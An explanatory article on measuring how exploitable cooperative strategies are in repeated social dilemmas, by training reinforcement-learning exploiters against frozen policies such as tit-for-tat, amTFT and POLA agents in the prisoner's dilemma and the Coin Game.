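# Testing a cooperative strategy by training reinforcement-learning exploiters against it

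## What does it mean for a cooperative strategy to be exploitable?

A cooperative strategy is exploitable if another player can do better by taking advantage of it than by cooperating with it. Researchers can test for this by keeping the strategy (the *tested policy*) fixed and using reinforcement learning to train a second agent (the *exploiter*) to earn as much as it can against it. The strategy passes the test if the exploiter learns to cooperate, but has a weakness if the exploiter learns to cheat and profits from it.

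How bad a weakness looks depends on how we measure exploitability. The standard definition is meant for games such as poker, where one side wins what the other loses. It is misleading in games where both sides can gain by cooperating, which are the games where cooperative strategies matter.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the most common payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against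 a defector. But if both players follow this reasoning, each gets 1 when they could have had 3.

When a game is repeated, a player can answer a defection in a later round. This can sustain cooperation only if nobody knows which round is the last. Players who know that the game ends at round 100 have no reason to cooperate in that round. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually let the game continue after each round with a fixed probability. Equivalently, they use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply payoffs by δ once for each round that has passed. A payoff of 3 in every round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), and multiplying this total by (1 − δ) gives the per-round payoff of 3. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026),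 in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, train their agents with δ = 0.96, which corresponds to a game of 25 rounds on average.

Three simple strategies recur in this literature: always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is the best-known conditional cooperator, meaning a strategy that cooperates with cooperators and retaliates against defectors.

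In reinforcement learning, a strategy is called a *policy*, which gives the probability of taking each action in each situation the agent can observe. After acting, the agent receives a reward, which in this game is the payoff of the round. The learning algorithm has the agent try many actions and shifts the policy towards those that were followed by more reward.

An exploiter is trained to find a *best response*, a policy that earns the most possible against a given fixed policy. The best response to always-cooperate is to defect every time, which earns 5 a round. Defecting every time is also the best response to always-defect, but it earns only 1 a round. The best response to tit-for-tat with δ = 0.96 is to cooperate throughout, which earns 3 a round. Permanent defection would earn 5 once and 1 in every later round, an average of 1.16 a round after discounting. With a low enough discount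 factor, defecting becomes better than cooperating. A policy can have more than one best response. For example, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both earn 3 a round against tit-for-tat, so an exploiter might learn either.

### Zero-sum games need only one number

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. A player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent. Neither player can guarantee a higher average, so 0 is the *value* of the game.

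Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the shortfall of a policy π from this value when it meets its worst opponent:

shortfall(π) = v\* − v(π, b(π))

where v\* is the value of the game, b(π) is a best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against it. Averaging the shortfall over the two players' positions gives the usual exploitability score. Suppose the player who wants the coins to differ shows heads 60% of the time. The best response is to show heads always, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, so the opponent earns 0.2 a round and the player loses 0.2. The shortfall is 0.2.

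That one figure is enough to work out the opponent's gain (0.2), the player's loss (0.2) and the gap between their payoffs (0.4). It makes no difference whether the opponent wants to help itself or hurt the player, since, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out, an opponent who maximises its own reward in a zero-sum game also minimises the player's. A score of zero guarantees that no opponent can beat the policy on average. *Student of Games* (2021) calls such play "perfect defence" and considers only two-player zero-sum games, because the guarantee means less in other games.

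### Three measures for a social dilemma

Applying the same formula to the prisoner's dilemma gives odd results. The most a player can guarantee itself is 1 a round, by always defecting. Always-defect therefore has no shortfall and would count as perfectly unexploitable, even though two copies of it earn 1 each a round when they could earn 3 by cooperating. Tit-for-tat's worst opponent is also always-defect, which holds it to 0 in the first round and 1 afterwards, or an average of 0.96 a round at δ = 0.96. Its shortfall is only 0.04. But a self-interested exploiter would not play always-defect against tit-for-tat, because it would earn 1.16 a round instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating. The strategy that hurts tit-for-tat most is therefore no longer the one that earns the exploiter the most.

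Lee and colleagues run into the difference when they train exploiters against a learning rule of their own. In matching pennies, the rule's loss equals the exploiter's gain. In the prisoner's dilemma it does not, and one has to choose which of them to count. Let *e* be what the exploiter earns per round and *p* what the tested policy earns. With 3 a round to each player under mutual cooperation, the quantities to keep apart are:

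- exploiter's gain = *e* − 3, what the exploiter earns beyond what cooperating would bring it;
- tested policy's loss = 3 − *p*, what the tested policy forgoes compared with mutual cooperation;
- payoff gap = *e* − *p*, the difference between the two in the same games.

When always-defect plays always-cooperate, *e* = 5 and *p* = 0, so the gain is 2, the loss is 3 and the gap is 5 per round. The gap always equals the gain plus the loss when mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff. The loss minus the gain is the total payoff that the exploitation destroys, which here is 1 point per round. In a zero-sum game the loss always equals the gain, which is why a single number was enough.

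Tit-for-two-tats is exploitable in a slightly subtler way. It is a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat that retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers retaliation. The opponent gets 5 and 3 in turn, averaging 4, while tit-for-two-tats gets 0 and 3, averaging 1.5.

| Tested policy | Opponent | Opponent earns | Tested policy earns | Exploiter's gain | Tested policy's loss | Payoff gap |
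|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Alternates defection and cooperation | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-tat (δ = 0.96) | Always-defect | 1.16 | 0.96 | −1.84 | 2.04 | 0.20 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss alone can mislead. Tit-for-tat loses more against a defector (2.04) than tit-for-two-tats does against the alternating opponent (1.5), but the gain shows that a self-interested opponent benefits only from cheating tit-for-two-tats and does worse by cheating tit-for-tat. The payoff gap can mislead too. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a player beats its opponent by 2.10 to 1.30, a gap of 0.80, but it would have earned 3 by cooperating, so its gain is −0.90. An exploiter trained to maximise the gap may therefore learn the opposite behaviour from one trained to maximise its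 own payoff against the same policy.

Published figures also differ in their baseline. Lee and colleagues calculate the exploiter's gain by subtracting what tit-for-tat would earn against the same tested rule from the exploiter's payoff, so tit-for-tat stands in for cooperating. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a measure called Safety, which is what a policy earns against a defector minus what a defector earns against a defector. For always-cooperate this is 0 − 1 = −1, much smaller in size than the loss of 3, because the comparison is with mutual defection. The paper's other measure, IncentC, is what a partner earns by cooperating with the policy minus what it earns by defecting. For always-cooperate this is 3 − 5 = −2, the exploiter's gain with its sign reversed. None of these figures measures whether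 a gain is also unfair, which is a separate dispute.

### Why cooperation has to be conditional

The problem with always-cooperate is general, and Lerer and Peysakhovich include it in their definition of a social dilemma. They call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' payoffs. A pair is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. A social dilemma is a game in which no cooperative policies form an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate earn 6 a round between them, the highest possible sum, but either could gain 2 a round by defecting.

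Players can still reach cooperative *payoffs* in equilibrium. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. Two players using it earn 3 each in every round, and neither can profit by deviating if the discount factor is high enough. They never carry out the threat, but it deters both from defecting. If one player cooperated regardless of what its partner had done, the partner could defect and earn an extra 2 per round without losing anything in later rounds.

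Tit-for-tat works in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy correctly counts two tit-for-tat players as a Nash equilibrium if the future matters enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich remark that the pair is not in equilibrium, since the best response to tit-for-tat is always to cooperate, but tit-for-tat earns the same 3 a round against itself and so is a best response too. The pair does fail a stricter condition, that each strategy should remain a best response after any history of play. If one player defects by accident, the other retaliates and the two take turns getting 5 and 0, which averages 2.5, so the second player would have done better to forgive.

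Conditional cooperation needs memory. In Coins, one of the games that Lerer and Peysakhovich use, two players move around a grid and earn a point for every coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. The current grid doesn't show who took whose coin earlier, so a policy whose only input is that grid can't reward or punish past behaviour. Memory makes retaliation possible but does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium for players who remember everything.

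Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models. They call an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. This describes the agent's behaviour but doesn't specify how much evidence it should wait for. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, cooperates conditionally, but because it waits for two defections in a row, an opponent can still exploit it by defecting every other round.

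### What a tournament leaves open

Researchers have traditionally judged such strategies by entering them in tournaments. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat won, and won again in a second tournament with 63 entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in 63% of the runs. But the entrants had known the results of the first tournament, and many had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to work well with it. When Knight and colleagues widened the field to 272 strategies, the best of the original entries came 16th, and 11 of the top 16 had been trained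 by an optimisation algorithm. The new leaders appear to have succeeded partly by exploiting weaker strategies.

A strategy's tournament score is an average over the opponents that entered, so it can hide a large loss to one opponent. Tit-for-two-tats came third on average score in a later tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, but it can still lose 1.5 points a round to an opponent that exploits its pattern. In zero-sum games too, a strategy's loss to a strong opponent can be much smaller than the most it could lose. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker, a simplified version of poker, and it lost 0.72 a game to a strong opponent. An exact best response would have won about 2.4 a game against it, averaged over the two seats.

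Small panels of fixed opponents are still common. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has language models play ten rounds against each of tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect and a player who chooses at random. It uses these opponents as standard settings for comparing models, which is reasonable, but as a test of exploitability they would miss many weaknesses. For example, tit-for-two-tats would cooperate fully with tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. Always-defect would score only 18 points against it over ten rounds, compared with 30 for cooperating. The random player would average 33, a small enough gain to be easily attributed to luck. The alternating opponent, which is not on the panel, would score 40. Against a deterministic policy, an opponent can play 1,024 different sequences of moves in a ten-round game, and a fixed panel tries very few of them.

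*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that testing against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit those opponents' quirks while remaining exploitable themselves. It proposes computing an exact best response instead, which is feasible in small games. For larger games, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest replacing the standard defector with a learner that maximises its own payoff, and seeing whether it finds a way to cheat.

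## How is an exploiter trained against a fixed policy?

Researchers freeze the tested policy and train only the exploiter. Because the tested policy no longer changes, its replies are part of the exploiter's environment, just like the rules of the game. This makes training the exploiter an ordinary single-agent problem, so researchers can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Reducing the game to a single-agent problem

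Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write the reduction out. A two-player game consists of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward for each player and a transition rule T, which gives the probabilities of the next state. These depend on the current state s, the exploiter's action a and the tested policy's action b. If the tested policy always chooses b with the same probabilities π(b | s), one can average over its choices:

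T′(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s, a, b)

The same averaging gives the exploiter's expected reward for playing a in state s. The tested policy no longer appears as a player, which leaves a *Markov decision process*, the standard problem of reinforcement learning, with the states, actions, transitions and rewards of a single agent. Gleave and colleagues applied this reduction to zero-sum contests between simulated robots, but it works for any payoffs as long as the tested policy stays fixed. If that policy were also learning, T′ would change during training, and what the exploiter had learned could become outdated.

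The formula also assumes that the tested policy's reply depends only on the state s. A conditional cooperator responds to what happened earlier, so s has to include whatever information it uses from earlier steps. For tit-for-tat, this is the exploiter's previous move. For tit-for-two-tats, it is how many times in a row the exploiter has just defected (none, one, or at least two). For a recurrent neural network, it is the entire, long list of numbers that the network carries from each step to the next.

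The exploiter often can't see the tested policy's memory. In three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues used, the tested policies were recurrent networks, and the exploiter could observe the other robot's position but not the numbers inside its network. The exploiter may then need a memory of its own to predict from past play what the tested policy will do next.

### Tit-for-tat as a two-state problem

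Tit-for-tat is simple enough to solve by hand. This example uses the usual payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a discount factor of 0.6. The game has two states. Tit-for-tat is about to cooperate in state c and about to defect in state d. The game starts in c, and the next state is c if the exploiter cooperates and d if it defects.

Let V(c) and V(d) be the largest discounted totals that the exploiter can earn from each state onwards. Each must equal the better of two options, where an option is worth its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. These are the Bellman equations:

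V(c) = max{3 + δV(c), 5 + δV(d)}

V(d) = max{0 + δV(c), 1 + δV(d)}

In each pair of brackets, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. Littman notes in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With two states and two actions, there are only four policies of this kind. Two of them cooperate in c and therefore never reach d, so both cooperate throughout. The third always defects, and the fourth alternates by defecting in c and cooperating in d.

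Suppose that alternating is best. Then V(c) = 5 + 0.6V(d) and V(d) = 0.6V(c), which gives V(c) = 5/(1 − 0.36) = 7.8125 and V(d) = 4.6875. Cooperating in c would be worth 3 + 0.6 × 7.8125 = 7.6875, which is less. Defecting in d would be worth 1 + 0.6 × 4.6875 = 3.8125, also less. Both equations hold, so alternating is the best response. Multiplying by 1 − δ = 0.4 turns the totals into payoffs per round:

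| Opponent of tit-for-tat (δ = 0.6) | Opponent earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Exploiter's gain | Tested policy's loss | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 2.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Alternates, defecting first | 3.125 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |

The alternating player takes 5, then accepts 0 in the next round so that tit-for-tat will cooperate again. Its average payoff is below 3, but alternating gives a higher discounted return because each 5 comes before the 0 and the discount factor shrinks later payoffs.

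The same calculation works for any discount factor δ. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 5 − 4δ a round, which is more than 3 if δ is below 1/2. Alternating earns 5/(1 + δ), which is more than 3 if δ is below 2/3. If δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, a tester who tried only always-cooperate and always-defect would pass tit-for-tat, because neither earns more than 3. A trained exploiter could earn more than 3 by finding the alternating strategy.

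*Value iteration* reaches the solution without guessing, by starting with both values at 0 and repeatedly recalculating the right-hand sides. In the first sweep, defecting looks better in both states (5 against 3 in c, and 1 against 0 in d). In the second, cooperating looks better in both (6 against 5.6, and 3 against 1.6), so tit-for-tat would look safe if the calculation stopped there. From the third sweep on, defecting is better in c (6.8 against 6.6) and cooperating is better in d (3.6 against 2.8), which is the alternating strategy.

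The exploiter in this example also has to remember its own last move, because that move distinguishes c from d. Without memory, it can only cooperate with some fixed probability q in every round, which earns it 2.6 + q − 0.6q². The maximum is about 3.017, at q = 5/6, so the test would show a gain of 0.017 when the true figure is 0.125.

### Early experiments

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) used Q-learning to train learners against a fixed tit-for-tat. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each move, it shifts this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discount factor δ times the highest estimate for the next situation. It requires no knowledge of how the opponent works.

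In the experiments, which Barto (1996) describes in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks*, the payoffs were one tenth of those used here. The simplest learner saw only each player's last move. This gave it four possible situations with two actions each, so its policy depended on eight estimates. It chose almost at random at first, then steadily less so until, after about 6,200 rounds, it always took the action with the higher estimate.

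Sandholm and Crites tried 19 discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95, with 100 runs of 100,000 rounds at each. The learner came to defect always at 0.2 and below, to alternate from 0.25 to 0.65 and to cooperate from 0.7 upwards. This is the best response in all 1,900 runs. (Alternating overtakes constant defection at exactly 1/4, where the two tie.)

Sandholm and Crites were studying the learners, and they chose tit-for-tat as the opponent partly because theorists already knew the best way to play against it. Their results can also be read as a test of tit-for-tat, which failed at a discount factor of 0.65 and passed at 0.7. So the result of such a test on a conditional cooperator means little unless the discount factor is given. When two learners played each other, clear cooperation seldom emerged even at 0.95. Barto attributes the difficulty to each learner facing a changing environment.

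Littman used trained opponents as a test in 1994, in a zero-sum game of soccer on a 4 × 5 grid. He froze each of four trained "champions" and used Q-learning to train a "challenger" against it. One champion, which had also learned by Q-learning, won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written program, but none against its challenger. Littman points out that every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. This champion's policy was deterministic, and neither the random player nor the hand-written program had found the defence against it.

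Searching for strategies that do well against fixed opponents is older still. To do this, Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. He wrote each strategy as a string of 70 letters, C or D. Sixty-four letters gave the strategy's move after each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six stood for imaginary moves before the game began. The 2⁷⁰ possible strings, about 10²¹, are far too many to try one by one.

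Axelrod began with 20 random strings. Each played 151 rounds against each of eight entries from his second tournament, which he had picked because results against them predicted results against the whole field. Strings with higher scores had more offspring, which combined parts of two parents and occasionally had a letter changed at random. He continued for 50 generations and repeated the process 40 times.

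Most runs produced strategies much like tit-for-tat. In 11 of the 40, however, the median strategy scored above 450 points, compared with 428 for tit-for-tat. These strategies defected in the first round and used the opponent's response to judge whether they could exploit it. If they couldn't, they made amends and usually cooperated from then on. They exploited one of the eight opponents, but this approach led to somewhat less cooperation with two others.

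The score was a weighted average over all eight opponents, so the algorithm searched for a best response to a mixture. This tests each opponent less thoroughly than a separate search would, because the best response to the mixture may leave one opponent unexploited if trying to exploit it would lose more against the others than it gained.

### Four kinds of exploiter

Q-learning is a form of *value learning*, in which the exploiter estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. It suits small problems. The estimates converge to the true values if the exploiter keeps trying every action in every state and changes its estimates slowly enough. Without exploration, the method can fail badly. Barto describes learners that start with estimates of zero or less in a game with positive payoffs, and then forever repeat the first action they tried in each situation.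 The table of estimates also grows quickly as the exploiter remembers more rounds. Crandall and Goodrich, who later adopted Sandholm and Crites's method of using recent moves as the state, normally keep only one round. Three rounds have 64 possible histories and ten have over a million, so researchers usually replace the table with a neural network for longer memories.

*Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust the probabilities of actions after each batch of games, without first estimating the value of every action. This works well when actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints. Gleave and colleagues used a popular version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. They rewarded the exploiter only at the end of each game, for winning.

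Because these methods improve the current policy in small steps, they can get stuck. Suppose that an exploiter facing tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6 already cooperates nearly always in state c. Cooperating throughout yields 7.5. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation yields 5 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 7.7, but defecting from then on yields only 6.5. An occasional defection therefore raises the exploiter's expected payoff only if its chance of cooperating in each round spent in d is above two-thirds. If the chance is lower, the algorithm makes defection in c even rarer, and tit-for-tat passes the test.

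Axelrod found the same trap in his evolved populations. Once they had settled on reciprocity, opening with a defection lowered a strategy's score unless it already had a good way to use what it learned. Q-learning is less prone to this because it estimates the value of defecting in c on the assumption that the exploiter will take the best action in d, whether or not it currently does.

Timbers and colleagues approximate the best response with *tree search*, in which the exploiter looks ahead before each move. It simulates many continuations from the current position, with the tested policy choosing the other player's replies. A neural network trained on the results of earlier games suggests which moves to examine and estimates the value of positions where a simulation stops. In poker the exploiter doesn't know the opponent's cards, so each simulation draws a possible hand in exact proportion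 to its probability, given how the tested policy has bet so far. Searching with the real cards would let the exploiter act on information no genuine opponent could have.

*Evolutionary search* needs only a final score for each candidate, so it can work on strategies of any form, including ones with no probabilities to adjust. However, the score doesn't show which moves produced it. Axelrod's version used about 24,000 rounds per generation, or 1.2 million per run.

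These methods require different levels of access to the tested policy. Value learning, policy gradients and evolutionary search need only *black-box play*, in which the exploiter sees just what the policy does in actual games. Gleave and colleagues gave their exploiters unlimited black-box play but no view of the network's weights or internal activity. Tree search must *query the policy* about positions that may never arise in a real game, and in games with hidden information it also needs the probability of each action. An exploiter with *access to the weights* can read the policy's memory directly or calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would alter the policy's actions. More access can reveal more weaknesses, but those that can be found only with the weights may matter less if real opponents will never have the weights.

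### A protocol for the test

1. Freeze the tested policy. Switch off all learning, but leave its memory working within each game and reset that memory between games.

2. Choose the exploiter's reward and discount factor. An exploiter that maximises its own payoff measures the gain. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6 it should alternate, whereas one trained to minimise tit-for-tat's payoff or to maximise the payoff gap should always defect.

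3. Choose the exploiter's access: black-box play, queries or weights. Choose its memory too, which should be at least long enough to track what the tested policy remembers.

4. Train the exploiter and record how much play it uses. Gleave and colleagues trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the tested policies had received. They also tried 100 random combinations of training settings, and such tuning is part of the cost of finding an exploit.

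5. Repeat the training from different random starting points (*seeds*). Gleave and colleagues used five. If each run had the 11-in-40 success rate of Axelrod's algorithm, five runs would all miss the exploit about one time in five.

6. Evaluate the trained exploiters on fresh games, with learning and exploration switched off. This matters most when the tester reports only the best of several exploiters, because the best training score may owe something to luck. Gleave and colleagues played 1,000 games for each pairing.

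7. Run a cooperating player against the same tested policy, under the same conditions. Its payoff is the baseline for the exploiter's gain, and it may be below 3 if the tested policy sometimes defects on cooperators. Simple opponents make useful further comparisons. In one of Gleave and colleagues' games, where a robot tries to stop another from reaching a line, the trained exploiter won 86% of the time. A normal opponent won 47%, and one that moved at random won less than 1%, so strange behaviour alone did not explain the result.

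8. Report the exploiter's gain, the tested policy's loss and the payoff gap, together with the discount factor, the access and the training budget. In poker research, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, found that papers were hard to compare because they used different measures. The budget adds information that the payoffs lack. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a player can be, but an exploiter would need far more training to beat the strong program.

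## What have exploiters found in simulated social dilemmas?

Sandholm and Crites could check their learners against theory because tit-for-tat has only two states and every move in the prisoner's dilemma is clearly a cooperation or a defection. Later researchers ran the test in games where an agent has to learn what cooperating involves, the best known of which is the Coin Game.

### The Coin Game

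Lerer and Peysakhovich call this game Coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

The players' combined score therefore rises by 1 when a player takes a coin of its own colour and falls by 1 when it takes one of the other player's colour. The players do best together if each collects only its own colour, but each can earn more by taking every coin. If both do so, about half the coins they take are the other player's colour, so the gains and losses cancel and both average about 0.

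Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use different versions of the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich use a 5 × 5 grid with at most one coin on it, and their training games last 500 steps on average. Lee and colleagues use a 3 × 3 grid with two coins and games of 16 steps.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, which makes no sense in the Coin Game because a step to the left might lead to a player's own coin or to the other's. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed a version called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) that responds to how much the partner gains from a move.

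1. Before the test, train two kinds of policy in self-play, where an agent plays copies of itself. Agents rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs learn a cooperative policy, which takes only coins of its own colour. Agents rewarded with their own payoff learn a defecting policy, which takes every coin.

2. Begin the game with the cooperative policy. After each move by the partner, check whether the cooperative policy would have made the same move in the partner's place. If so, the partner's *debit* for that step is 0.

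3. If not, simulate the game many times from the current position. Half the simulations start with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and both players follow the cooperative policy from then on. The debit is the difference that the move makes to the partner's average reward.

4. Add the debit to a running total, and keep cooperating while the total is below a threshold.

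5. When the total passes the threshold, use more simulations to find how many steps of defection would cost the partner more than it gained, multiplied by a safety factor above 1. Play the defecting policy for that many steps, then reset the total and cooperate again.

Suppose a partner gains 1 point by taking a coin of the wrong colour, and would earn 0.1 points a step under cooperation and nothing during the punishment. With a safety factor of 1.5, the punishment has to last more than 15 steps. The debit includes the partner's gain of 1 but not the agent's own loss of 2, because the punishment only has to make cheating unprofitable.

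Measuring gains also prevents needless punishment. A partner that takes a different route to the same coin gets the same payoff, so its debit averages 0. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with a version of grim trigger that defects forever once the partner makes any move the cooperative policy would not have made. Harmless differences triggered this version so easily that it earned only 2 points a game against itself, the same as constant defection.

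The threshold stops errors in the simulations from triggering punishment, but it also lets a partner keep small gains that total less than the threshold. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that without such errors, and under certain conditions, a partner can do no better than cooperate.

### Scores against a fixed defector

Lerer and Peysakhovich first tested amTFT against fixed opponents, with 1,000 games per pairing. It earned 63 points against itself, compared with 68 for the pure cooperative policy. On Safety, which compares a strategy's payoff against a defector with what a second defector would earn, amTFT scored −16 and the pure cooperator scored −58. On IncentC, which measures what a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting, amTFT scored 33 and the pure cooperator scored −41.

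Their full results also provide enough data to calculate the measures used for the prisoner's dilemma. The baseline here is what each tested policy and a purely cooperative partner earn when paired. Two pure cooperators earn 68 each, while amTFT earns 69 and its partner earns 65.

| Tested policy | Defector earns | Tested policy earns | Exploiter's gain | Tested policy's loss | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
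| Pure cooperator | 109 | −56 | 41 | 124 | 165 |
| amTFT | 32 | −14 | −33 | 83 | 46 |

The defector beats amTFT by 46 points but would have earned 33 more by cooperating. It still earns far more than the 2 points it gets against another defector, because amTFT resumes cooperating after each punishment and the defector again gains at its expense.

Lerer and Peysakhovich found a similar pattern in a modified version of Pong, where a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. The players do best by hitting the ball gently back and forth without scoring. A partner of amTFT earned 2.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whereas a partner of the pure cooperator earned 14 less by cooperating.

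These scores show that an agent doesn't benefit from always defecting against amTFT, but it might still benefit from subtler cheating, such as defecting only when the punishment is likely to be mild.

### Training a new agent to cheat

Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's strategy in the Coin Game and trained a new agent from scratch to maximise its own payoff against it. The new agent learned to take every coin when the fixed player was a pure cooperator, but it learned to cooperate when the fixed player used amTFT. With amTFT, both players earned higher payoffs than when the fixed player always defected.

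 A learner earns more by exploiting a pure cooperator than by cooperating with amTFT, but it does so at the cooperator's expense.

This experiment is stronger evidence for amTFT than the tests against fixed opponents, because the learner was free to find its own way to cheat. It doesn't rule out that a learner could cheat for a small gain that stays under the punishment threshold.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also report that agents trained against the frozen defector learned very slowly. The defector reached the coins so quickly that beginners seldom collected any, which left them little reward to learn from. A tester who stopped training early could mistake this lack of progress for robustness.

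In Pong, the retraining failed altogether. Punishment comes some time after the offence, so it deters only a learner that gives enough weight to later payoffs. The training algorithm, A3C, was unstable when later payoffs had that much weight. The evidence that amTFT resists exploitation in Pong therefore comes only from fixed opponents.

### A search opponent exploits POLA agents

An agent can do well against an opponent that always defects and still be exploitable. The clearest example involves POLA (proximal learning with opponent-learning awareness), which trains an agent to account for how its opponent will learn. POLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, so an opponent that optimises for longer might find an exploit that this training did not cover.

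In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) tested whether cooperative agents could be exploited in the Coin Game, using a 3 × 3 grid, 50 steps per game and a discount factor of 0.96. Their review of earlier work describes POLA's cooperation as non-exploitable, but their experiments show that it can be exploited. They compared six POLA agents, trained from different random seeds, with three agents trained by their method, Best Response Shaping (BRS). BRS trains an agent against an approximate best response. Each pair of agents played 32 games.

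The exploiter used tree search, simulating the other player's moves with the frozen agent's policy. The search needs no training, so it avoids the instability that spoiled the Pong experiment.

The search opponent earned more against the POLA agents by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating. It always cooperated with the BRS agents, and both players' returns were very close to those of two constant cooperators.

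| Measure | POLA | BRS |
|---|---|---|
| Return against always-defect | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Return against itself (full cooperation: 0.34) | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Search opponent's behaviour | Defects for a gain | Cooperates |

The two tests rank POLA and BRS in opposite orders. Against an always-defect opponent, POLA looks safer because it loses less than BRS, though both do much better than a constant cooperator, which gets −0.31. But the search opponent can profit by cheating POLA and finds no profit in cheating BRS.

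Records of games between the two kinds of agent suggest why. POLA agents began by cooperating only 56% of the time, compared with over 99% for BRS agents, and they defected much more often. A constant defector gains little against an agent that is quick to defect. However, when a POLA agent had cooperated and its opponent had defected, it cooperated again 69% of the time, while a BRS agent did so only 16% of the time. An opponent that cooperates enough to keep a POLA agent cooperative can therefore often defect without immediate retaliation.

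This explanation is tentative because the 69% comes from only 72 cases, all in games against BRS agents, and the search opponent may have exploited another weakness.

The averages also hide differences among the POLA agents. Four of the six cooperated with copies of themselves, but the search opponent and other POLA agents exploited them. The other two exploited constant cooperators and failed to cooperate with themselves. The search opponent did not outscore these two, but Aghajohari and colleagues found that constant cooperation was not the best response to any of the six.

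The POLA result is stronger evidence than the BRS result, because finding one profitable way to cheat proves that an agent is exploitable, while a search that finds none may have missed one. The BRS result also comes from only three trained agents.

An agent can also resist exploitation without being cooperative. Aghajohari and colleagues trained another version of BRS without self-play. The search opponent earned considerably less against this version than against ordinary BRS, and had to cooperate a great deal to get a little cooperation in return. The agents trained without self-play also exploited opponents that always cooperated, and did not cooperate with copies of themselves. A tester who looked only at how much an exploiter gained would have missed these faults.

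### Experiments that train no exploiter

Testing strategies against always-defect can rank them in the opposite order from testing them against a best response, so it matters which one a paper used. Some experiments described as tests of exploitability train the wrong player to measure it.

*Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) adds a "status-quo loss" to ordinary training, which has each agent consider what it would earn if both players kept repeating their last moves. This makes one-sided exploitation less attractive during training, and pairs of agents trained this way learned to take almost only their own coins.

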